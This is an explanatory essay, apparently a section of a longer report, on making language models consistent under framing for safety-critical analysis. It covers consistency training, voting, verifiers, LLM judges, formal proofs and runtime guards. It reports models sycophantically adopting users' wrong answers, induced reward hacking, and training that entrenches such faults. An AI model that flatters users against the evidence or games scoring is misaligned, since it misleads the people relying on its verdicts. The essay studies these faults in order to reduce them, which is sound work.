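Suppose cautious inspectors recommend withdrawing a certain valve 90% of the time and relaxed inspectors 30% of the time. If cautious inspectors wrote 80% of the reports that say "40% failed" but 30% of those that say "60% passed", the best prediction gives "withdraw" a probability of 78% after "40% failed" and 48% after "60% passed". A model that imitated these reports perfectly would therefore show a framing effect. There is little direct evidence that this happens in practice. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) notes that models learn from human text with framing-sensitive patterns, but leaves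 the root causes of bias to future research.

The other suspected cause is preference tuning, the training on people's ratings. It can teach a model sycophancy, a tendency to shift its answer towards the user's stated belief even when that belief is wrong. Pres and colleagues note that OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained about its sycophancy.

A rater who sees one reply at a time may have no way to notice that a model's reasoning is inconsistent. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, describe a question about oil spills and plant nutrients. When the prompt favoured no answer, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills reduce the nutrients available. When the prompt favoured another option, it reasoned that oil breaks down and increases them. Each argument looks acceptable alone. Chua and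 colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's replies on one exam contained reasoning that followed the cue in the prompt and was logically coherent.

### Training a model on its own answers

If a model answers a question correctly without an irrelevant cue, that answer can serve as the training target for the prompt with the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. Both start with a plain prompt u, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and a wrapped prompt w, which puts a cue such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of u.

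Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the output. The developer submits u to the model and records its reply y, which is probably (B). The developer then adjusts the weights to make that same reply more likely after w:

minimise −Σ log P_θ(y_t | w, y_<t),

where y_t is the token at position t in the reply and y_<t is everything before it. If the cue has reduced the probability of "B" to 0.4, that token adds 0.92 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.95, it adds only 0.05. Nobody has to supply the correct answer.

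Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works inside the network. Activations are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The developer records them while the original model reads u, then trains the model to produce the same ones while it reads w:

minimise the average of ‖h_θ(w) − h₀(u)‖² over all layers and shared tokens,

where h₀ gives the original model's activations and h_θ those of the model in training. The comparison covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, which in the example are the question and its options. A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When Irpan and colleagues copied the plain activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the wrapped prompt, it avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

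They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025, with its extended reasoning switched off. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and measured sycophancy by adding a wrong suggestion to the same questions.

| Training | Avoided the user's wrong suggestion | Correct on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Matching outputs | 89.2% | 89.1% |
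| Matching activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Imitating an older model's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Matching outputs reduced how often the model chose the wrong suggestion from 14.0% to 10.8%, but lowered its general ability by about one point. The gain from matching activations was within the margin of error. The last row, where the target answers came from GPT-3.5, shows why they should come from the model itself. Models that started out more sycophantic improved more. Gemma 3 27B improved from 67.8% to about 80% with either method, and its exam score rose slightly.

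These are real improvements, but 10.8% is still more than one question in ten, although the model would have made some of those mistakes without any suggestion. The improvement also seems to be only in behaviour. Training Gemma 3 4B to match its outputs on plain and wrapped prompts made its answers more alike but moved the activations for the two kinds of prompt further apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have counted that as systematicity, because they wanted the same representation behind the same answer.

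### Newer methods

Matching outputs has a weakness, which is that the model practises only on replies recorded in advance. It never has to recover from the sycophantic sentences that it writes itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by letting the model write its own reply to w during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only u, then scores every token:

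δ_t = log P_θ(y_t | w, y_<t) − log P₀(y_t | u, y_<t).

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 after the user's suggestion, and the frozen copy gives it 0.02 without the suggestion, δ is about 3.4. Training then makes that token less likely.

Han and colleagues tested this on three open models that reason before they answer. Before training, the models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. Training on recorded replies reduced this to 11.2%, and on-policy training reduced it to 8.1%. On-policy training also harmed general ability less. For example, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability after training on recorded replies, but no more than about seven after on-policy training. However, on-policy training was slower, taking about 48 hours in total for three runs, compared with two and a half hours for six runs on recorded replies.

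In one of their examples, a model trained on recorded replies was asked what increases the risk of lung cancer, with a note that "a leading expert" favoured saturated fat. The model recalled the relevant clinical trial and identified the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but then chose saturated fat because the expert had. The on-policy version of the same model kept to the evidence.

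Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried two further targets inside the network, the feed-forward layers and the attention weights. They compared four methods on sycophancy, averaging over five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Matching attention weights did best on their main test, removing about 98% of a biasing cue's effect. Matching the feed-forward layers removed about 81%, and both did better than matching outputs. On a second test, built from MMLU, activation consistency training did best, removing about 97%.

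Developers can also train a model so that its behaviour matches its own account of that behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning so that the rule a model states predicts what it does. This training can change either the behaviour or the stated rule, so a model that breaks its rule can learn to follow it or to state a looser one. Only the first result is acceptable in safety work, because a model must not relax a corrosion limit to fit its own verdicts.

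### Choosing what to ignore

All these methods depend on someone deciding which differences between prompts are irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to choose the plain prompts and the ways of altering them. The choice is easy when a user gives an opinion about 2 + 2. It is harder when the prompt includes "the inspector who opened the vessel thinks it should be withdrawn", because the inspector has seen the vessel and the opinion is evidence. A model trained to disregard opinions in general would discard that evidence.

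Pres and colleagues reply that it is usually easier to say how two answers should be related than what the right answer is. They suggest that language models could do much of this by writing related prompts and judging whether pairs of answers agree. This is reasonable for paraphrases, but it becomes circular if the judging model is itself sensitive to framing, since it may then fail to recognise that two wordings state the same facts.

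Poorly chosen training examples could also teach a model to avoid whatever the user suggests. Both Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues used data in which the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model could do well by learning this habit. If it did, an engineer who correctly suspects a cracked weld would get worse advice for mentioning it, and tests with only wrong suggestions would not reveal the problem. Chua and colleagues instead had the user suggest an option at random, so the suggestion was sometimes right and carried no information about the correct answer.

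### Cues that were not in the training

Nobody can list every irrelevant cue in advance, so the case for training depends heavily on whether a model trained to ignore some cues will also ignore others. Pres and colleagues hope it will, by analogy with instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow kinds of instructions they weren't trained on.

Chua and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, on a single cue, in which the user suggests an answer. They then tested it on that cue and eight others, using new questions. For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

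| Cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the training cue) | 23% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 17% |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact | 14% | 6% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 59% |
| Two answers swap places | 51% | 49% |
| Average of all eight unseen cues | 43% | 27% |

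Some invariance carried over to the unseen cues, whose average effect fell by 37%, compared with 12% in a control model trained further on its own replies to plain prompts. The reduction was 20% when the training data had only one phrasing of the user's suggestion instead of many. But the results for individual cues ranged from a large improvement to almost none, and Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern that predicted which cues would improve.

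More recent results are also mixed, and reducing one form of sycophancy evidently doesn't guarantee reducing another. Han and colleagues tested their models on new questions and 60 templates for the user's suggestion, but the templates all suggested an answer, as in training. Gautam and colleagues report that none of the methods they tried worked on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic. In one of their runs on Gemma 3 4B, training removed 99% of the effect of suggested answers on MMLU questions, but the model's sycophancy rate on the Anthropic benchmark was still 76.6%.

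Training's failure to correct the effect of answer order matters most for framing. Chua and colleagues suggest that it failed because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. Similarly, neither "60% succeed" nor "40% fail" is a neutral wording with biasing text added, so a developer has no obvious unbiased reply to use as the training target. Set-LLM's change to the network, described earlier, solves the problem for order but not for rewording.

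Training can sometimes make a model more consistent without relying on a removable cue. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training Qwen-2.5 7B to give consistent answers to maths questions in different languages. Agreement improved greatly, both between languages and between repeated answers in one language. Translations differ in every word, so this gives some hope that training could also make answers consistent across different framings of a question. But equivalent framings of a hazard are harder to produce and check than translations of a maths problem, which a developer can generate automatically and which all have the same answer.

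### An attempt aimed at framing

DeFrame deals with framing directly, but through prompts, without changing the network. The model gives a first answer and then rewrites the question in the opposite framing, for example by turning "A is better than B" into "B is worse than A". It compares the two versions, writes itself a short guideline for answering both fairly, and revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model for each question.

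Lim and colleagues developed DeFrame to reduce social bias. They define framing disparity as the bias score under positive framings minus the score under negative ones, so a model that is equally biased under both framings has a disparity of zero. On questions about disability from the bias benchmark BBQ, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.9 under positive framings and 13.1 under negative ones, a disparity of about 12 points. DeFrame reduced the disparity to 0.2. Across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it reduced framing disparity on BBQ by 92% on average. Other prompting methods often lowered average bias but left much of the disparity.

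The 92% figure needs some caution because it comes from questions that leave out the information needed for an answer, so the correct reply is always "unknown". A model that replied "unknown" to everything would have no framing disparity. BBQ also has versions that supply the missing information, and testing on these would show whether a model still answers when it should. On a different benchmark, which counts harmful replies to written requests, DeFrame cut Llama 3.1 8B's harmful replies by almost two thirds but narrowed the gap between framings by less than half.

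DeFrame shows that some models can reduce a framing effect when a procedure makes them consider both wordings. A developer could use the revised answers as training targets, which would supply the clean reply that framing otherwise lacks. It is unclear whether the trained model would handle kinds of reframing it had never seen.

### Rigid models and consistently wrong ones

A model that has learned to ignore wording may also ignore a relevant change. "Only 60% passed, after a repair" and "only 60% passed, before a repair" differ by one word, and that word could change the verdict. Irpan and colleagues list this among the risks of their method, and Pres and colleagues say it is an open empirical question when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. The sycophancy tests don't measure this, because they vary the cue and keep the facts fixed. A stable exam score is also weak evidence that a model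 would notice a relevant change, since exams don't repeat a question with one fact altered. The formula that Pres and colleagues propose could help if developers trained on relevant changes as well as equivalent framings.

The risk that training will make a model consistently wrong is better documented. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made open models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems in which the user had the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too, such as a claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. They next applied the two methods that Irpan and colleagues had compared to these models. Matching activations raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only two of 20 runs. Matching outputs raised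 the rate by 10.0 points, but the runs varied so much that the increase could be due to chance.

This is compatible with the results for Gemini because Irpan and colleagues started with models whose plain answers were usually good, while Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts. Consistency training carries whatever is in the plain answer over to other prompts. The same two methods reduced another induced fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one prompt to the next and strengthens those that are stable.

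They also found that preference tuning can protect a model from becoming more sycophantic. Across several methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models without instruction tuning but left it almost unchanged in the tuned versions. This complicates the idea that preference tuning causes sycophancy, although an experiment that induces sycophancy artificially can't show where it normally comes from.

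If a model answers 90% of plain questions correctly, and training makes it give the same answer under all six framings of each question, its strict accuracy is 90%, compared with the 53% calculated earlier for independent errors. But training on its own answers gives the model no new information about the other 10%, which it now gets wrong under every framing. Irpan and colleagues avoid entrenching bad behaviour by keeping only examples in which the model's original behaviour was good. Someone has to identify those examples, so the method loses part of the advantage of training without correct answers.

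### A test that would settle more

The most persuasive evidence would come from an experiment that withholds some kinds of reframing from training. Developers could train a current model on several other kinds, such as replacing the percentage passed with the percentage failed, or changing the order of presentation. People outside the project would then write the test, using cases from real hazard analyses and kinds of reframing the developers had not seen. Each case would need several equivalent framings and at least one version with a relevant change. Users' suggestions would have to be right as often as wrong, so that a model couldn't succeed by contradicting them. A control model would receive the same amount of training on its own answers without the paired prompts, as in the experiment by Chua and colleagues.

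The case for training would be strong if the model's strict accuracy on reframings not used in training came close to its accuracy on plain questions, and if the model still changed its verdict whenever the facts required it. If the gains appeared only on the kinds of reframing used in training, developers would have to identify the important wordings for each field, and any they missed would remain a source of systematic faults.

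## The case that consistency must come from the surrounding system

When training leaves framing effects in a model, engineers can still try to keep them out of the final verdict. On this view, a model may be inconsistent as long as the system around it is consistent. Much of computing already works this way. Memory chips and communication lines corrupt single bits all the time, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), but error correction lets programmers treat the machines as exact.

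S(x, n) is the conclusion the whole system reaches about case x under framing n. Invariance to framing requires that S(x, n) = S(x, n′). The model itself can answer differently under the two framings, as long as another part of the system removes the difference.

### One form for every case

Canonical restatement means rewriting every case into one fixed form before anyone analyses it. For a batch of valves, the form might have fields for the number tested, the number that passed, the number that failed, the acceptance limit and any repairs. In a batch of 50, "60% passed" and "40% failed" both become "50 tested, 30 passed, 20 failed", and the model that gives the verdict never receives the original sentence. Let c(x, n) be the completed form. If

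c(x, n) = c(x, n′),

the model receives the same string in both cases and, with deterministic inference, returns the same verdict.

This holds for any model, even one that is very sensitive to framing, but it moves the problem to the step that fills in the form. If the facts come from sensors or a maintenance database, a short program can fill in the form, and wording has no effect. A person or a language model has to read a written inspection report, and if a model does it, the report's wording may affect the entries. Entries are at least easier to check than a page of analysis, because an engineer can submit several framings of one case and compare the forms field by field. Accuracy on each field has to be high, though. A model that fills in each of 12 fields correctly 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole form right in 94% of cases.

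A form can also remove relevant information. If no field records whether the valves passed before or after a repair, both cases produce the same form, and the system misses the difference every time. The designers could add a space for other information, but that would let the original wording back in. The fixed form also introduces its own framing. A form that lists failures first might make every verdict more cautious, so experiments are needed to test whether restatement improves the advice as well as making it more consistent.

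### Small steps and votes

Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, a system that divides a long task into the smallest possible steps and takes a vote on each. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. One wrong move spoils the solution. At a 1% error rate per move, the formula LeCun uses gives a chance of success of 0.99¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵, which is effectively zero.

MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the solving strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

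A symmetry gives the chance that such a vote picks the right answer. Suppose each run is right with probability p, the runs are independent, and all the wrong runs agree on one alternative, which is the worst case. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Reversing every vote in it produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and that has probability (1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏpʲ. The ratio between the two is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever j is. The odds of a right decision are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and

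P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing s steps without an error is P(step)ˢ. For p = 0.99 and the 20-disc puzzle, the results are:

| Required lead k | Wrong decisions per step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

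Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The number of runs is also modest. Reaching a lead of k votes takes about k/(2p − 1) runs per step on average, or 4.1 when k is 4.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small conversational model with an error rate on the order of one in 1,000 steps, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. MAKER also discarded replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, because such replies were wrong more often. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

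The vote corrects a mistake before the next step can build on it, which answers the argument from compounding errors, at least for tasks of this kind. Small steps can also reduce the effect of framing, because a call that only compares a wall thickness with a corrosion limit can leave out the owner's name, as an ordinary pipe-checking program does.

But the puzzle came with its steps already defined and a strategy that always works. Meyerson and colleagues call following such steps execution, which they distinguish from insight. They leave insight mostly to future work, though they report promising early trials of it on multiplying large numbers. Much of the skill in a hazard analysis is deciding which questions to ask. If a model chooses the questions, it makes those choices, which are sensitive to wording, before any vote on the answers.

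### Errors that every run shares

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. The model from earlier returns "safe" on 70% of runs and "unsafe" on 30%. If one answer must lead by ten votes, the system returns "safe" 99.98% of the time, which removes nearly all the run-to-run variation. If the equipment is unsafe, the system is almost certain to be wrong.

A framing that sways every run has this effect. Suppose a pressure vessel should be withdrawn, and an analyst can describe it in six equivalent framings. In four of them the model answers "withdraw" on 90% of runs, and in the other two on only 20%. The formula gives these chances of reaching the right verdict:

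| How the system votes | Lead of 3 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Within one of the four favourable framings | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| Within one of the two misleading framings | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| Across all six, with a framing drawn at random for each vote | 89% | 99.6% |

Taking more votes within a single framing makes the verdict depend even more on the wording. Voting across framings works here because the model is right on an average of 67% of runs across the six framings. If four framings misled it and two did not, the average would be 43%, and requiring a larger lead would make the wrong verdict more likely. The system also has to use the same set of framings however the analyst words the question. A program that only paraphrases the question might turn "60% passed" into "six in ten passed" and keep the slant.

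Shared errors appeared even in the Tower of Hanoi. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both runs. But in the full puzzle, more steps had two wrong first votes than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding badly formatted replies reduced these double failures. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few positions were so much harder. They suggest also paraphrasing the prompt but didn't test this, so the comparison in the table remains a calculation.

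When different wordings of a question produce different verdicts, reporting the disagreement may be more useful than taking the majority verdict. If four wordings give "withdraw" and two give "keep in service", the system could send the case to an engineer along with the split, which would show the engineer that the verdict depends on the wording.

### Programs that accept or reject

A verifier is a separate program or procedure that checks a model's output and can reject it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed an influential version in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The language model suggests a plan, and a set of critics tests it. Some critics check hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible at that point in the plan, and others judge style. If any critic finds a problem, a controller combines the criticisms into a new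 prompt and the model tries again. The system releases a plan only when it passes every critic that checks a hard requirement.

The guarantee comes from the critics, so it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the plan or how the user worded the request. The model determines only how often the system finds an acceptable plan. In Blocks World, a standard exercise in stacking blocks, feedback from a plan checker raised GPT-4's success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic of the task, the rate was about 10%. Even then, any plan the system returned was correct according to the checker's model of the task.

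*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on four kinds of scheduling problem, with up to ten attempts per problem. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3% to 40% on itineraries for trips between cities, and from 8% to 24% on detailed travel plans with budgets and other constraints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 73% to 89% on calendar scheduling. These models are now old, but how the system failed is still relevant. In the remaining 11% of calendar problems, it produced no schedule instead of a wrong one.

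For a plant with a safe resting state, no answer is usually much better than a wrong answer. Failing to answer is still a kind of inconsistency, because one wording of a request may produce an acceptable plan while another produces none. Two wordings may also produce different plans that both pass the checks. The checks guarantee that every plan that passes meets the stated requirements. This is weaker than S(x, n) = S(x, n′), but may be enough if those requirements cover everything that matters for safety.

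Safety-critical analysis often has no ready-made verifier. Gundawar and colleagues took theirs from the benchmarks' own code, so a correct schedule was already fully defined before they began. Verifiers are also most useful when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. They help less with a yes-or-no verdict on a pressure vessel, because a program that can check the verdict against the facts can usually work it out without a language model.

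External checking suits mathematical proof better than almost anything else. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model's invented steps do no harm when it writes proofs, because a proof checker rejects them and makes the model try again. The checker can be a small program that people verify separately. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read through. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the core of Lean's checker exists in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Repeated runs of one model lack this independence.

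### When the verifier is another language model

Few safety questions have a checker like Lean's, so developers often ask a second language model to judge the first one's output. Kambhampati and colleagues warned against this for hard requirements. In their graph-colouring experiments, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own solutions than when it gave only its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones.

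*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges are consistent. The researchers collected 300 model replies about advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and automated decisions, such as hiring, plus 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. Six models from 2024 and 2025 answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe. The researchers then translated the replies into five languages and rewrote each of the 300 in ten ways.

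Raw agreement looks reassuring in their results. On the regulated and automated-decision replies, GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts agreed across rewordings 98.9% of the time. But a judge that says "safe" at random 99% of the time would agree with itself 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

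which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. GPT-4o mini scored 0.13, and the six judges ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Alpha can be harsh when nearly every verdict is the same, since a few changes lower it a great deal. In safety work, though, the rare "unsafe" verdicts are the ones that matter, and a judge that loses them when the wording changes is a poor verifier.

Different judges agreed even less. On the same English replies, alpha between the six judges was −0.04 for safety, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.60 for the replies about violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the regulated and automated-decision replies as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the others accepted most of them. The models were apparently applying different criteria. A majority vote among such judges would hide that disagreement, and replacing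 one judge could change the verdict.

Some of the rewordings made the endorsement stronger or more cautious, which could justify a new verdict, and the study had no correct answers to compare with. It therefore shows that the verdicts changed, but not how often they should have stayed the same. One difference is hard to justify, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a Hindi translation as unsafe for lacking warnings but marked the English original, which also lacked them, as safe. From a sample of its verdicts, the researchers judged that the model was better at detecting what a reply contained than what it left out. That is a serious weakness for reviewing hazard analyses, where the dangerous error is often a missing hazard.

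A second model may also share the first one's mistakes. In the earlier example of a model that gives dangerous advice once in 100 cases, an independent reviewer cut the rate to one in 1,000. If the framing that misled the model also makes a reviewer miss eight bad answers in ten, the rate falls only to one in 125.

### Formal rules and ordinary programs

A more radical arrangement takes the verdict away from the language model. The model translates the case into formal statements, and an ordinary program applies the rules. For the pipes, the rule might be

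withdraw(pipe) if thickness(pipe) < limit(pipe).

The owner's name and the tone of the report can't affect the verdict, as with the pipe-checking program described earlier. A developer can build such a program using methods that IEC 61508 already covers.

The program itself may contain errors, but language models have made it much easier to prove that software has particular properties. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The work began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it, but can never cover every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project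 restated the tests' expected outcomes as properties of the compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. For each, they show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Anthropic says the work took a few weeks. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

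The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory, and it doesn't exclude other kinds of bug. Within those limits, it covers every input, which no set of test scores can do.

The project largely avoided turning prose requirements into code, the step that matters most for framing. Its requirements already existed as code in the fuzz tests, and "does not crash" means much the same for every library. A requirement for a reactor or an infusion pump, however, usually starts as prose.

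### How the translation can depend on framing

"The pump must not run while the valve is closed" and "The valve must be open whenever the pump runs" are logically equivalent, since both exclude a running pump with a closed valve. But a language model writing a control rule might turn the first into "if the valve closes, stop the pump" and the second into "if the pump starts, open the valve". On a plant where opening the valve releases gas, the difference could be fatal. A checker could still prove that each program follows its own rule.

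Formal translation therefore has the same weak point as canonical restatement. Let f(x, n) be the formal statement and E the program that executes it. The system is invariant to framing if f(x, n) and f(x, n′) are logically equivalent, but E receives only one statement and can't detect that another wording would have produced a different one. Formal statements are easier to compare than prose, because an engineer can have a model translate several framings of a requirement and use a theorem prover to check whether the results are equivalent. If they aren't, a person has to decide which version is right. The check doesn't catch an error that all the translations share.

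Such systems already exist. Wang, Farrell and colleagues describe one, SpecVerify, in *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn written requirements into properties for an automatic verifier to check. They evaluated it on nine control systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin.

A verifier's approval can mean very little when the formal statement is weak. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an earlier team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples on a set of simple coding tasks. Of those, 94.7% had no clause stating what the result should be, and only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a definition in a specification. The method's example prompt didn't ask for such clauses, and a program without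 one can still be correct, but the verifier had proved other things, such as that the program would finish.

Vempaty and colleagues then required every program in their own system to refer to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification.

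Finding the right rule is hard even for strong models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in open-source software, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. By writing informal proofs of correctness, the model found all 21 when the researchers stated the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. It may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training, but that would have helped in both conditions.

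In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and assumptions become the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, but people without that interest make the same point. In the New York Times article *Cyber Defence*, Metz notes that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people and AI agents drafted the specifications together when Google DeepMind verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal in 2026. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the compiled program and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

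This division of labour is reasonable for safety analysis, because people need to agree on a formal rule only once and can then apply it to thousands of cases. They can spend weeks arguing about the wording of a corrosion rule, which they could never do for each inspection report.

### A simple guard around a complex component

When safety engineers can't verify a component, another way to use it is to surround it with a simple one that they can verify. Control engineers call this runtime assurance, and a well-known version is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the plant in normal conditions. A monitor checks its commands and, if one would lead towards danger, switches control to a plain backup that engineers have verified thoroughly.

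The monitor has to act while the backup can still cope. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can bring the plant to safety, and let g(s, u, d) be the state that follows when the plant is in state s, the controller issues command u and a disturbance d occurs. The monitor allows u only if

g(s, u, d) is in R for every disturbance d that the designers consider possible.

Suppose the pressure in a tank must never exceed 10 bar and can rise by 0.2 bar per second, and a shutdown takes five seconds to work. The pressure could rise by 1 bar in that time, so the shutdown must begin by 9 bar, or lower to allow for sensor error. The monitor that triggers the shutdown only has to compare a pressure reading with this limit, and because it receives no text, wording cannot influence it.

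Such a guard performs the safety function and has to meet the numerical target, while the language model can remain unverified. This is probably the easiest way to fit a model into existing standards. But the guard must be independent of the model. If the model can change the pressure limit or supply the reading, its errors can disable the guard.

The model's own consistency still affects the risk, because the guard has to block every dangerous command the model issues. A guard that fails on one in 1,000 of these demands would allow about one accident in 1,000 years if the model issued one dangerous command a year. If a common wording in operators' requests made the model issue one a week, the interval would fall to about 19 years. At that rate, the guard would also have to meet IEC 61508's targets for failure per hour instead of its targets for failure per demand.

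A guard needs a quantity it can measure, a limit and a safe state to fall back on. Steering, dosing and pressure control often have all three, but a written hazard analysis has none. If a model leaves out a hazard because of how an engineer described the plant, no guard will detect the omission when the engineer signs the report. A guard may catch the consequences later, but only if its designers chose to measure the right quantity, and they may have based that choice on the same analysis.

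## The case that models already apply rules more evenly than people

A fourth position holds that a model only has to be more consistent than the experts it would assist or replace, and that it already is wherever someone has written the rules down. An engineer who signs a hazard report today can also miss a hazard because of how someone described the plant, and no employer expects an inspector to reach the same verdict under every possible wording.

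Experts are not always consistent. Wills notes that the order of the evidence can influence even judges when they assess criminal cases. Much of the evidence on models also comes from law, where researchers have given the same cases to judges and language models.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, using made-up briefs about a single issue of law. The precedent, an earlier ruling on a similar question, supported the lower court's decision for some judges and went against it for others. The researchers also varied the defendant's personal characteristics between judges, making him more or less sympathetic in ways that had no legal relevance.

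In the terms used earlier, the precedent was a relevant change and the defendant's character was an irrelevant one, like a change in wording. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would have the stronger effect. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

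Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges (the original paper counts 32). The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had behaved the same way in an earlier run of the experiment. Posner and Saran then tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

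GPT-4o therefore responded to the precedent and ignored what was irrelevant, while the judges did neither. But Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so the model may have given it too much weight. The experiment doesn't show whether its strong response was excessive or reflected proper respect for the law.

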